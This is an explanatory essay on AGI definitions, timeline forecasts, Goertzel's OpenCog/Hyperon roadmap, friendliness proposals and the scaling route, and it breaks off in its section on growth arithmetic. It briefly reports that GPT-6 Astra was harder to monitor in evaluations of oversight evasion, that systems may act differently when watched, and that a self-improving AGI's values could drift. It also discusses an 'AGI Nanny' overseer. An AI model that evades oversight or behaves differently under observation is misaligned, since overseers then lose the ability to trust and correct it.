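# Can beneficial human-level AGI be reached quickly, and what would it take?

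## What counts as human-level AGI, and why the dates differ

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can learn and do the broad range of intellectual tasks people can, and it is "human-level" when it does them as well as people do. Since the 2000s some researchers have argued that people could build such a system within about a decade if they deliberately set out to, and could make it beneficial in the process. Others think the date depends on computing power, or on scientific ideas that nobody has had yet. Still others think nobody should build it before they know how to make it safe. Some of the disagreement about dates arises because these people often mean different things by "AGI".

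Two people coined the term AGI separately. Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, used it in a 1997 paper that hardly anyone noticed. In 2001 Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, suggested it for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. According to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'* (Kahn, 2026), Goertzel had been considering "real AI" and "strong AI". He wanted a contrast with narrow AI, meaning programs that do one thing, such as IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion but could not apply that skill to any other problem without substantial reprogramming.

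Generality is separate from ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Musser (2026) points out in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that the first large language models were general though barely articulate. AI far more capable than people across most intellectual tasks is usually called superintelligence. The early AGI researchers expected it to follow AGI, since they saw nothing special about the human level, but in everyday talk people now conflate the two.

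### Forecasts and roadmaps

A forecast says what will happen, while a roadmap describes what could happen if people made the effort, including the goal, the milestones and obstacles on the way, and the resources needed. Their dates can differ by decades without contradicting each other. Someone who expects nobody to fund an AGI programme might think AGI unlikely before 2050 and still think a well-funded programme could reach it by 2040. An expert survey is therefore weak evidence against a roadmap unless the experts were also considering the effort the roadmap calls for.

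Conditional forecasts connect the two by giving a date on the assumption that people do some particular thing. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue for more of them in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND. They note that a decision-maker who knows only that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening learns little about whether a given action would change that chance. A 2009 survey had already asked AGI researchers how extra money would affect the dates they forecast.

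A technology roadmap normally runs from a known starting point to a desired result, but *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, the AGI roadmap that Adams, Arel and colleagues published in 2012, began with neither a clear starting point nor an agreed target. Its working goal came from Nils Nilsson, an early leader of the AI field.

### Three ways of defining the goal

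Nilsson proposed in 2005 that machines with real human-level intelligence would be able to do most of the tasks that people do for pay. He wanted engineers to build a general-purpose system with minimal (though extensive) built-in abilities that people could teach to do any of the thousands of jobs humans do, rather than thousands of special-purpose machines. The sample jobs on his lecture slides include financial examiner and computer programmer, but also housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper, so passing his "employment test" requires physical skills as well as intelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, listed several operational definitions of AGI and ranked Nilsson's as more demanding than one that requires a robot to go to university and earn a degree.

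OpenAI's 2018 charter uses a closely related test, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Kahn recounts reporting by The Information that OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft defined AGI as technology able to generate at least $100 billion in profits, a condition that depends more on markets than on cognitive ability.

Researchers at Google DeepMind instead measure systems by degrees. Their 2023 *Levels of AGI* framework treats breadth and performance as separate dimensions, so a system can be further along on one than on the other, and nobody has to name a single moment when AGI arrives. The framework has five levels, as 吴 (2026) notes in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, a Chinese commentary on the rival definitions.

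The framework left open how to measure the distance to human performance. The company's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these. For each faculty, testers would give an AI system a range of unpublished tasks. They would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then calculate what percentage of those adults the system beats.

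The result is a profile that shows the system's position on each faculty. A system that beats the median person on all ten can match the cognitive abilities of at least half the sample. One that falls below the median on even one faculty will probably struggle with some real-world tasks. A profile is useful because current AI abilities are so uneven. In March 2026, Kahn described models that beat most people at mathematics but trailed average people at learning from experience. For now, there are too few good tests to measure every faculty well. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the tests available for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

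The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a definition that people can attach a date to, based on jobs that are mainly non-physical. In every such occupation, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, as measured by human performance in 2025, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running the system may cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour.

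Neither the institute's test nor Nilsson's is clearly stricter. A system with no body could pass the institute's test but would fail Nilsson's, which includes the jobs of cleaner and roofer's helper. But Nilsson required only most tasks, so a system could pass his test while failing at a few professions, whereas failing at even one would delay the institute's milestone. Both tests differ from the DeepMind profile, which compares a system with ordinary educated adults. A system could beat the median adult on all ten of the profile's faculties and still be far from beating nine in ten tax lawyers at tax law.

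### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there," but left users to make up their own minds, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*. In an interview recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he called AGI a "blurry thing". He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise, but it had not happened that way.

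Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived" without defining the term. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia supplied the chips for Astra and had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February. That doesn't make him wrong, but he has used the term loosely. In March he had said "I think we've achieved AGI" when a podcaster asked whether AI could build a company worth $1 billion, but later in the same podcast he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero.

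The AGI Society, a scholarly body with its own conference and journal, responded by setting Astra's results beside the tests that researchers have proposed over the years. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) starts from the observation that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists. These are its main figures for Astra:

| Benchmark | What it involves | Score |
|---|---|---|
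| FrontierMath Tier 4 | very hard mathematics | 97.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | unfamiliar interactive puzzles | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | complex professional tasks | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | command-line computer work | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (with tools) | expert-level questions | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | office workflows | 41.4% |

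ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from ARC Prize, puts a system into small turn-based games without instructions, and the system has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has two scores on it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that they differ because the model was tested with two harnesses, the software that connects it to the game. With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write down, and its best score was 62.7 percent. Its best score was 99.9 percent with a second harness, built around OpenAI's own features, which preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations so that it could reuse earlier work.

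Memory seems to have mattered far more than reasoning effort. Astra scored above 96 percent at every reasoning setting, including none, with the second harness, but only 17.5 to 62.7 percent with the standard one. OpenAI had reported in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the same two features tripled an earlier model's scores.

Which number counts depends on what one thinks the test is for. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. Burnell and colleagues would rather evaluate a whole system with its built-in parts, though they concede that a person doesn't become more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Keeping a train of thought between moves seems closer to ordinary memory than to a calculator, so 99.9 percent is probably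 the fairer measure of what Astra's users get.

Even that score is limited evidence for AGI. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of levels, which is impressive for a test of learning on the spot. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize said that it was not claiming Astra was AGI. Astra's 41.4 percent on office workflows is more relevant to Nilsson's test or OpenAI's charter, though it is a share of one benchmark's tasks, not of jobs. Many of the other proposed tests, such as having a robot make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, require abilities that nobody had tested in Astra. The AGI Society also distinguished Astra's results from OpenAI's other results. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a more capable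 internal model had produced the proof and that Astra had formalised and verified it. The proof was still awaiting independent scrutiny when the AGI Society wrote.

Researchers who have thought about AGI for decades also disagreed. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI came with language models. He and Peter Norvig had made that claim in a 2023 essay because the models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from far less reading. Goertzel found that Astra did only things he could do himself, but faster. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales offered to eat his hat if Astra could do all the trivial things an eight-year-old can.

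### How the definition moves the date

AGI arrived by 2023 on one definition and is here now by Brockman's account, but the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave much later dates for its own threshold. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters". *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that most of the superforecasters earned the name by finishing in the top 2 percent for accuracy in a year of a US government forecasting tournament. In April and May 2026 the institute asked how likely it was that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and when this would happen if it did. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80 percent chance. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters'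 median was 2047.

People can easily drop the condition when they quote the result. If there is an 80 percent chance that AGI ever happens, and a 50 percent chance that it happens by 2050 if it ever does, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 40 percent. That chance would reach 50 percent sometime between 2050 and 2065. This calculation is rough because the figures are medians of separate answers, not one person's beliefs, but "experts expect AGI by 2050" slightly overstates what they said.

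The same panel gave much nearer dates for a narrower milestone, in which AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert expected this by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Even these dates may be too late. When the survey opened, AI could reach that success rate only on tasks that took people up to about an hour and a half, and both groups expected this to rise to between three and four hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR had already measured a model at three hours and six minutes. The panel also answered almost four months before Astra came out. This is a reason to treat the 2050 date for every non-physical occupation as uncertain, though it doesn't show that the date is wrong, since it depends on the slowest profession.

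The wording of a question can change a forecast more than new developments do. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047. The median for full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later. Part of that gap is real, since employers have to adopt a technology before it automates anything. But rephrasing the same definition can also shift answers by 10 to 15 years. Compared with the previous survey, a year earlier, the date for outperforming humans had moved 13 years closer and the date for full automation 48 years closer.

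Clearer definitions would not end the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions. Forecasts from prediction markets and models based on computing power centre on the 2030s. Individuals also revise their forecasts in both directions. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026), the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier again in 2026.

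### What "beneficial" adds

OpenAI's founders said in 2015 that they wanted to ensure AGI "benefits all of humanity". Such an AGI would have to meet at least two conditions. It must reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, which researchers call alignment (or "Friendly AI" in older texts), and its gains must reach people in general. An AGI that obeyed its owner perfectly would meet the first condition but could still be a disaster for everyone else.

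Neither condition has an agreed test, and the capability tests don't provide one. Burnell and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do, such as how willing it is to take risks and how well it fits human values. They leave these tendencies out of their ten faculties and say they need separate measuring tools. Tendencies are also harder to establish. One good demonstration can show that a system is able to do a job, but good behaviour has to hold up with users and in situations the testers never thought of, including ones where the system might behave differently because it can tell it is being watched.

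When OpenAI launched Astra, for example, Brockman called it the company's "most aligned model yet". OpenAI also acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor in evaluations of whether it could evade oversight, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The Next Web reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay on the same day that Huang announced AGI had arrived. In it, Pachocki argued that labs could not go on scaling at full speed for long, because none of them yet had good enough ways to align and monitor their models.

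## The view that a small, dedicated research programme could do it in a decade

Ben Goertzel has argued since the 2000s that people could build human-level AGI in about ten years if they tried hard enough. He gave a talk, and later a book of essays, the title *Ten Years to the Singularity If We Really, Really Try*. "The Singularity" means the point at which self-improving machines begin to change the world faster than people can follow. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's better-known date for it, 2045, comes from extrapolating trends such as the falling price of computing. Goertzel's ten years is an estimate of how long the work would take a capable group with steady funding, counted from when the group starts.

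This makes the claim hard to refute. More than ten years have passed since he first made it, but he can fairly answer that nobody funded the programme he had in mind. If so, the missed dates aren't evidence either way, and the claim has to rest on his account of why AGI had not arrived and on whether anyone has a plan that looks as if it would work.

### Too few people on the whole problem

Goertzel thinks the problem is that hardly anybody works on general intelligence as a whole. Most AI researchers work on particular tasks, and the few who take on the whole problem tend to look for one elegant algorithm that will solve it. He thinks a mind consists of many different processes that depend on one another, so the hard part is getting them to work together. If he is right, too few people are attempting that integration, and money can fix the shortage. He suggested funding a dozen of the right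 people or a hundred independent teams. He also co-wrote the 2009 survey on extra funding.

Funding a dozen people is quite a different bet from funding a hundred teams. A dozen people would cost little, but the funder has to know who the right people are, and they have to agree on a design. With a hundred teams, the funder doesn't need to pick the right people or design in advance. If each team had a 2 percent chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. That figure depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If all hundred teams lack the same necessary idea, or enough computing power, they will fail together, and the hundredth team will add almost nothing to the chance of success.

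Goertzel explains why so few people try with a story about the mathematician George Dantzig. As a graduate student at Berkeley in 1939, Dantzig came late to a statistics class and copied two problems from the blackboard, thinking they were homework. He handed in his solutions some days later and only then learned that both had been open problems. By analogy, AGI might look impossible mainly because everyone has heard that it is.

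The story shows that a reputation for difficulty can keep able people away from something within their reach, but not that AGI is within reach. Dantzig's problems were stated exactly, and he could tell when he had solved them. People also remember him because he succeeded, and we rarely hear about students who mistook an open problem for homework and got nowhere. The founders of AI were not intimidated either. In 1955 they proposed that ten scientists could make a significant advance in one summer. Adams and colleagues recount that the field made "many valiant efforts" at general intelligence and then largely settled for narrow systems.

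Goertzel's other analogy is the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb in about three years once the United States government fully backed it. It shows that concentrated effort can greatly shorten a schedule. It also lends some support to funding many teams, since the project pursued several ways of making bomb material at once, not knowing which would work. But the physicists already had the science they most needed. They had known about nuclear fission since the end of 1938, and by 1940 two of them had calculated that a bomb could be small enough for an aircraft to carry. No comparable calculation exists for AGI. The project also had more than 100,000 workers at its peak, so it is poor evidence for what a dozen people could do.

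Both analogies therefore assume the disputed claim that the remaining work is mostly a matter of effort. One would expect to find the argument for that claim in a roadmap.

### The 2012 roadmap

Adams, Goertzel and ten colleagues wrote the AGI roadmap that grew out of a workshop at the University of Tennessee in October 2009. They thought the greatest impediment to progress was "the absence of a common framework for collaboration and comparison of results". This differs from Goertzel's complaint about people and money, but the two are related, because funding a hundred teams is much less useful if nobody can tell which of them is ahead.

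Their goal was Nilsson's employment test, and they next needed to specify a setting in which success would be evidence of generality. They borrowed a list of eight characteristics from John Laird and Robert Wray, specialists in cognitive architectures, which are designs that join components such as memory, reasoning and learning into one mind-like system. The environment should be complex, with varied objects that interact, and it should keep changing. Patterns that matter to the task should appear on several timescales, so that reacting to the last few seconds is not enough. Other agents should affect how well the system does. The setting should allow complex, varied and new tasks. The interactions between the system, its tasks and its surroundings should be complex but limited. The system should have limited computing resources and exist continuously over a long period.

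Adams and colleagues tightened the list by requiring that objects have internal structure and that the environment be open, meaning that the system can't rely on a fixed library of objects and events. A chess program doesn't meet the second requirement, because no new kind of piece ever appears.

Laird and Wray also listed twelve requirements for the system itself. It must be able to work with symbols and hold large, diverse bodies of knowledge at different levels of generality, including knowledge tied to a particular sense, such as what something looks like. It needs beliefs that don't depend on what it currently perceives, and knowledge of how to control its actions and of its own thinking. It must be able to deliberate briefly or at length, and to learn in many ways, including bit by bit while it works.

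Adams and colleagues changed only the remaining requirement. Laird and Wray had asked for a "fixed structure for all tasks", whereas the roadmap requires only that nobody should have to reprogram the system for new tasks. The system may still reorganise itself drastically as it develops, as a child's brain does.

Laird and Wray had pointed out two difficulties with using such lists. Someone has to find tasks that call on all the characteristics at once, and a design that meets some of the requirements might be impossible to extend to the rest without losing what it already has. The workshop took on the first problem and left the second to individual research groups.

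### A map with places but no roads

Because each approach to AGI started from somewhere different, the map follows human development from birth to adulthood. Its vertical axis shows the psychologist Jean Piaget's four stages. Infants learn to perceive and move. From about two, children can represent things in their minds, though not consistently. From about six, they master basic logic and number. From adolescence, they can reason about hypothetical cases.

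The horizontal axis is based on Lev Vygotsky's work on how children learn through other people and their culture. It runs from internalisation (speech turning into silent thought), through the "zone of proximal development" (what a child can do with help but not yet alone), to the tools passed down through a culture, such as books and calculators. Full human-level intelligence is at the far end of both axes.

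Piaget's stages make a natural axis because they come in order. Moving along an axis based on Vygotsky's ideas isn't obviously progress, since a toddler uses cultural tools and a university student still learns with help.

The authors then placed seven milestones on the map. They call these scenarios, meaning tasks and the environment in which a system has to do them. The paper describes six at length, and the seventh, Nilsson's goal, is in the far corner.

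| Milestone | What the system would do |
|---|---|
| General video-game learning | Learn unfamiliar games from the picture, the sound and a controller, guided by the score |
| Preschool | Play, build and talk in a real or virtual nursery, and take psychologists' tests for young children |
| Reading comprehension | Work through the school reading curriculum, from picture books to criticism of a text |
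| Story and scene comprehension | Watch a film and retell it in words, or turn a story into a sequence of scenes |
| School | Join a real high-school class through an avatar and learn from its textbooks |
| Wozniak test | Enter a stranger's home and make a cup of coffee |
| Nilsson's employment test | Do most of the jobs that people do for pay |

In one sample task for the virtual preschool, Ben puts a ball in a red box while Sam is watching. Sam leaves, Ben moves the ball to a blue box, and Sam returns. The system has to say where Sam will think the ball is, so it must keep track of a belief it knows to be false. In the coffee test, named after the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the robot may ask the householder questions but gets no physical help. It also has to cope if it has knocked on the wrong door.

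Some scenarios let researchers skip abilities they can't yet build. In the school scenario, hidden human operators may handle speech recognition and scene analysis, so a team working on reasoning doesn't have to wait for one working on vision. The authors listed 14 areas of competence, from perception and planning to emotion and creativity, and wanted each scenario's tasks to cover them all, so that no one could choose only the tasks that suited their system.

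They deliberately left out any route from one milestone to another. Researchers using neural networks often expected to begin with perception and movement, while those using logic preferred to begin with language and inference. Any fixed order would have favoured one camp, and the authors wanted both to take part. They declined to turn the roadmap into a competition for much the same reason.

Because it omits routes, the roadmap gives almost no support to the ten-year claim or any other estimate of how long AGI will take, though it can help researchers compare their progress. The longest chain of dependent steps sets the minimum time for the whole job, so a programme manager needs to know which pieces of work depend on which others. Without routes, there is no way to identify that chain or work out a date or a budget. The problem that the workshop left to individual groups is another form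 of this one. If a design that passes the preschool test can't be extended to school, passing the test brought nobody closer to AGI.

The authors offered a rough gauge of progress instead. A system that did well in several scenarios, on tasks covering 25 percent of the competency areas, would be interesting progress. At 50 percent the progress would be very substantial, and at 90 percent its creators could say they were almost at human-level AGI. The authors admitted the gauge was not rigorous. The last 10 percent could easily take longer than everything before it, particularly if it includes the ability the approach handles worst.

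Later events also suggest that child development was a poor guide to the order in which AI would gain abilities. GPT-6 Astra excelled at very hard mathematics, which belongs near the top of Piaget's axis, before anyone had given it the coffee test. The video-game milestone has held up better. The 2012 scenario runs from something simpler than *Pong* to three-dimensional shooting games, and ARC-AGI-3 is a narrower version of it. The milestones are still used as tests. AGI Society included the coffee test and Nilsson's employment test among its comparisons in September 2026.

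### One architecture, six applications

Two years after the joint roadmap, Goertzel proposed his own route with Yu in *From here to AGI* (Goertzel and Yu, 2014). They acknowledged that the existing architectures were only partly built and had not been tested enough. They proposed to develop one architecture through six applications at the same time: video-game characters, mobile robots, genomics, conversation, theorem proving and learning to write programs. They considered it critical to work on all six at once, because a team that worked only on robots would be tempted to add tricks that help only robots, and working on the other five would expose those tricks. They thought the plan "could potentially be completed in a decade or less", but acknowledged that the time was hard to estimate.

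Goertzel was building an architecture called OpenCog, which he and his colleagues have since rebuilt as OpenCog Hyperon. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) describes a system organised around a shared store of knowledge, the Atomspace. The Atomspace is a network of nodes and links in which one link can join several nodes or point to another link. For example, one link could represent "Sophia is a robot", and a second link pointing to the first could represent "Tom doubts it".

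Hyperon keeps programs in the same store. They are written in its own language, MeTTa, which works mainly by matching patterns. In one of the team's examples, the store contains the statements that Sam is a frog, Tom is a cat and Sophia is a robot. A one-line program looks for anything that fits the pattern "*x* is a robot" and finds Sophia. Because the program is also an entry in the store, other programs can inspect it, reason about it and rewrite it. Ordinary Python code doesn't allow this, so the team wrote a new language. Goertzel had long thought AGI researchers should avoid doing that, having seen people set out to build AGI and spend 30 years on programming languages.

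Several different methods work on this store. One reasons with uncertain facts, another breeds and selects small programs, another looks for surprising patterns, and another decides which entries deserve attention. Neural networks can connect to it as well. The main hope is for what Goertzel calls cognitive synergy, in which a problem that stalls one method is passed to a method of another kind. Suppose a robot has to open an unfamiliar jar and its logic component has too many possible plans to check. The pattern finder might turn up a memory of a similar lid, the program breeder might try variations on what worked then, and the result would go back into the store as a fact the logic component can use.

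Long chains of reasoning are hard for the logic component to find because the number of possible chains grows so quickly with length. Nil Geisweiller, its lead developer, wants the system to record which chains succeeded and use that record to learn rules about what to try first. He notes that the system has to succeed at least once before it can learn what success looks like. He hopes it could start with easy proofs and then apply what it learned from other problems, but says how far this would work "remains to be seen".

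The case for building human-level AGI in ten years depends on cognitive synergy, because without it, integrating the components just produces a large amount of software. Components that share a store might help one another when they get stuck, or they might fill it with poor guesses and slow one another down. Researchers could test this directly by removing one method and seeing whether the others get worse at their own work.

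### The plan and what came of it

Hyperon is at least the fourth in a series of related systems. In the late 1990s, Goertzel's company Webmind tried to run large numbers of pattern-finding agents across the internet, but the hardware of the time could not handle it. Webmind's successor, Novamente, introduced the Atomspace. In 2008 the team released large parts of Novamente as open-source software called OpenCog. Around 2020 they decided that OpenCog was too slow and too hard to use, and that it needed to be rebuilt almost from scratch.

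In the meantime, people used OpenCog for robots, finance, genomics, predicting patients' risks from clinicians' notes, and a virtual dog that played fetch, according to its project page. Several of these match the applications in the 2014 roadmap, but the page describes them as "side quests", whereas the roadmap had made them central to its plan.

The name OpenCog was meant to convey a large community of outside developers as well as open code. Goertzel wrote in 2023 that the project had "pretty much failed" to build that community. He blamed software that was never easy to use, a lack of simple and exciting demonstrations for newcomers to build on, and AGI's unpopularity until recently. Goertzel and colleagues added that a small group had done most of the Hyperon work in a "somewhat insular manner". Workshop participants had hoped that a shared framework would bring separate groups together,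 but the project led by one of the roadmap's authors had not attracted them.

The new plan was to finish an alpha version around the end of March 2024, with the MeTTa interpreter and a distributed Atomspace as its main components, and then to recruit developers in earnest. Early demonstrations were to include an assistant that plays *Minecraft* and an editable memory for the language models behind several humanoid robots. Another project would look for clues to human ageing in flies that live five to eight times longer than normal. The team said its pre-alpha systems lacked many abilities of an ordinary one-year-old, but it still saw an opportunity to reach human-level AGI in the next three to ten years, between 2026 and 2033. The 2014 roadmap's decade would have ended in 2024, so the latest date in the estimate had moved back nine years between 2014 and 2023.

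In November 2025 ASI Alliance, a group that includes Goertzel's organisation SingularityNET, announced the Hyperon AGI Framework Alpha 1. ASI Alliance's *What exactly is the Hyperon AGI Framework Alpha 1?* describes it as the framework's first public release, though the code had been open for some time. Counted that way, the release came more than a year and a half later than planned. Goertzel said the team now had "extremely fast and scalable" versions of the Atomspace and MeTTa, but that work remained. The software ran quickly on sparse tasks with many patterns, while modules for denser workloads were still to come. An article carried by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC that December listed pilot projects in games, bioinformatics, mathematical tools and social robots.

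If the speed claims hold up, Alpha 1 fixed real faults in OpenCog. But it is a set of tools for building intelligent systems, and the announcement includes no score on any test of general ability, so readers can't tell from the announcement whether cognitive synergy works.

By 2026 the project was making more use of large language models, whose limits had helped to motivate it. In 2023 the team had written that no system centred on such models would reach human-level AGI, partly because the models were bad at long chains of reasoning. They have since become much better at this, as Astra's mathematics score shows. *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* (Goertzel, 2026) describes agents called OmegaClaws, which combine language models with knowledge graphs built on the Atomspace. Goertzel was also experimenting with early versions of OmegaHive, a loop meant to turn AI-written code into cumulative progress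 towards AGI. At the 2026 AGI conference he had met many people who were already asking groups of agents to read AGI papers, including his own, and turn them into a working system.

This is a sensible way to use what is available, but it makes the original idea harder to test. When an OmegaClaw does something impressive, the language model might be mainly responsible. Comparing the same model with and without the Atomspace would be better evidence than any demonstration. Goertzel's *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network* (2026) reports "a string of breakthroughs" with OmegaClaw and invites researchers, executives and investors to join a new venture. That he was still looking for people and money supports his complaint that nobody ever tried his programme at full scale, but it doesn't show that the programme would have worked. Money could have sped up the rewriting and the documentation,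 but whether it would have produced synergy is unknown.

### Nine ways to make a friendly outcome more likely

Goertzel wanted the ten-year programme to produce an AGI that was good for people. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, begin by giving up on guarantees. A mathematical proof that an AGI will stay friendly would need new mathematics and a formal definition of friendliness. It might also need a formal description of the physical world, for which physics has no complete theory. They thought the realistic aim was to improve the odds, and they were writing for open projects such as OpenCog. (The Singularity Institute, now MIRI, preferred closed development and was looking for provable safety.)

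Several of their proposals concern how to build and raise the system. Engineers should give it the capacity for every kind of ethical understanding that people have, which Goertzel and Pitt match to kinds of memory. People can judge a new situation by remembering a similar one, by reasoning from principles or by relying on decent habits. Teachers should then instruct the system in stages, much as they would a child, because a lecture on justice means little to a system that hasn't learned to share. It should also have stable, explicit top-level goals from which it works out smaller ones. This would depart from the human model, since people drop their goals, contradict themselves and often abuse power when they get it.

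Their own system was a long way from this. The OpenCog characters of the time had top-level goals such as keeping up their energy, reducing uncertainty and seeking company. Goertzel and Pitt say they did not choose the social goals to promote friendliness. By 2023 the Hyperon team had a more specific proposal to include a language model tuned to predict human ethical judgments and let the system consult it before acting. Goertzel and colleagues had found that language models were very good at such predictions, but warned that people might trick them into misreading a situation. Even if the model predicted perfectly what people consider right, the system's goals would still have to motivate it to act on those judgments.

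Other proposals deal with an AGI that starts to improve itself. The early stages should be fairly slow and involve people throughout, so developers should give the AGI a strong motive to consult others before each change. This is nearly the opposite of locking it in a sealed environment. Developers should also create a community of AGIs with similar ethics that can correct any member that goes wrong. Goertzel and Pitt concede that such a community offers no protection if one member suddenly becomes far more capable than the rest while its values change.

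The proposal would also connect the system closely to the "global brain", meaning people together with the internet, so that it learns its values from a wide range of humanity. For example, large numbers of people could train it by playing alongside it in online games. Because the internet tends to sort people into groups who already agree, the proposal also calls for tools that help people with opposed views reach a real consensus. The model for this is a method used in South Africa towards the end of apartheid, in which opponents worked through possible futures together in detail. The hoped-for result is a blend in which everyone recognises enough of their own view, rather than an average of all views.

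The last two proposals are about timing. The eighth is to advance AGI software and the theory of AGI ethics together at a measured pace, so that researchers can revise their ideas as they learn from each step. One way to enforce this would be an "AGI Nanny", a system of roughly human-level intelligence that watches over the world and blocks anything more advanced until people are ready. The paper finds no reason in principle why this couldn't work, but it gives no good answer to how such a system would come to power ethically or what would happen if it misbehaved.

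The ninth proposal, to develop advanced AGI "sooner not later", is meant to support the eighth. Computers, programming languages and algorithms keep improving whether or not anyone is working on AGI, so the later work on a given AGI design starts, the less time it will take. If serious work starts early, slow tools will limit its pace, and ethicists will get years of experience with weak systems before strong ones exist. A late start would mean the computing power is already there when somebody finds a workable design, and people who care little about ethics can "rush ahead with brute force approaches". Goertzel and Pitt thought governments were very unlikely to prevent this with a ban, so they preferred to start while the tools were still slow.

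The argument is partly sound, because theory written without any systems to study is likely to miss things. But it depends on early work not speeding up progress elsewhere. An impressive early system would attract money and talent, and some of that would go into faster chips and better tools. This would shorten the slow period that the early work was supposed to take advantage of. The careful developers must also keep their lead or persuade others to adopt what they learn. That is harder for an open-source project, because careless developers can use its code too. Goertzel and Pitt acknowledge that a malicious group could copy the code and build something dangerous from it. They still lean towards openness, because outsiders can find flaws in public code and because they distrust small groups that claim to know what is best for everyone.

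The ninth proposal also depended on AGI progress being slow. In 2012, Goertzel and Pitt wrote that it was slow enough for practical work to be "in no danger of outpacing" ethical theory. By September 2026 that had changed, as the warning from OpenAI's chief scientist suggests. Someone who accepts Goertzel and Pitt's reasoning can conclude that the world should have started earlier, but a faster programme in 2026 would no longer give ethics the head start that was their reason for hurrying.

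## The view that scale and automated research are the fastest route

While Goertzel's programme depended on getting a new design to work, the leading AI companies have mostly put more resources into a method that already works. They train larger models with more data and computing power, improve them through practice on tasks that can be scored, and use them to do a growing share of the research behind the next models. People who favour this route tend to expect AGI soon. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues noted that some credible forecasters, including leaders of the top laboratories, put it one to four years away.

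Developers first train a neural network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing, adjusting its parameters slightly after each error. Researchers found that performance improves quite predictably as the network, the data and the compute grow together. These "scaling laws" gave companies a reason to pay for a larger model before anyone knew exactly what it could do.

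In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as writing a program that has to pass certain tests, and training strengthens whatever led to a good score. This stage used to be a small addition, but *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Shane Legg, reports that the later stages of training have begun to use as much compute as the first, or more. A model that predicts better is also a better starting point for reinforcement learning. For example, OpenAI built its reasoning models o1, o3 and o4-mini on GPT-4o, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow*.

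### The growth arithmetic

The argument for speed relies on effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. If a new training method reaches the same performance with half the compute, a company can do as much with its existing chips as it could have done with twice as many under the old method.

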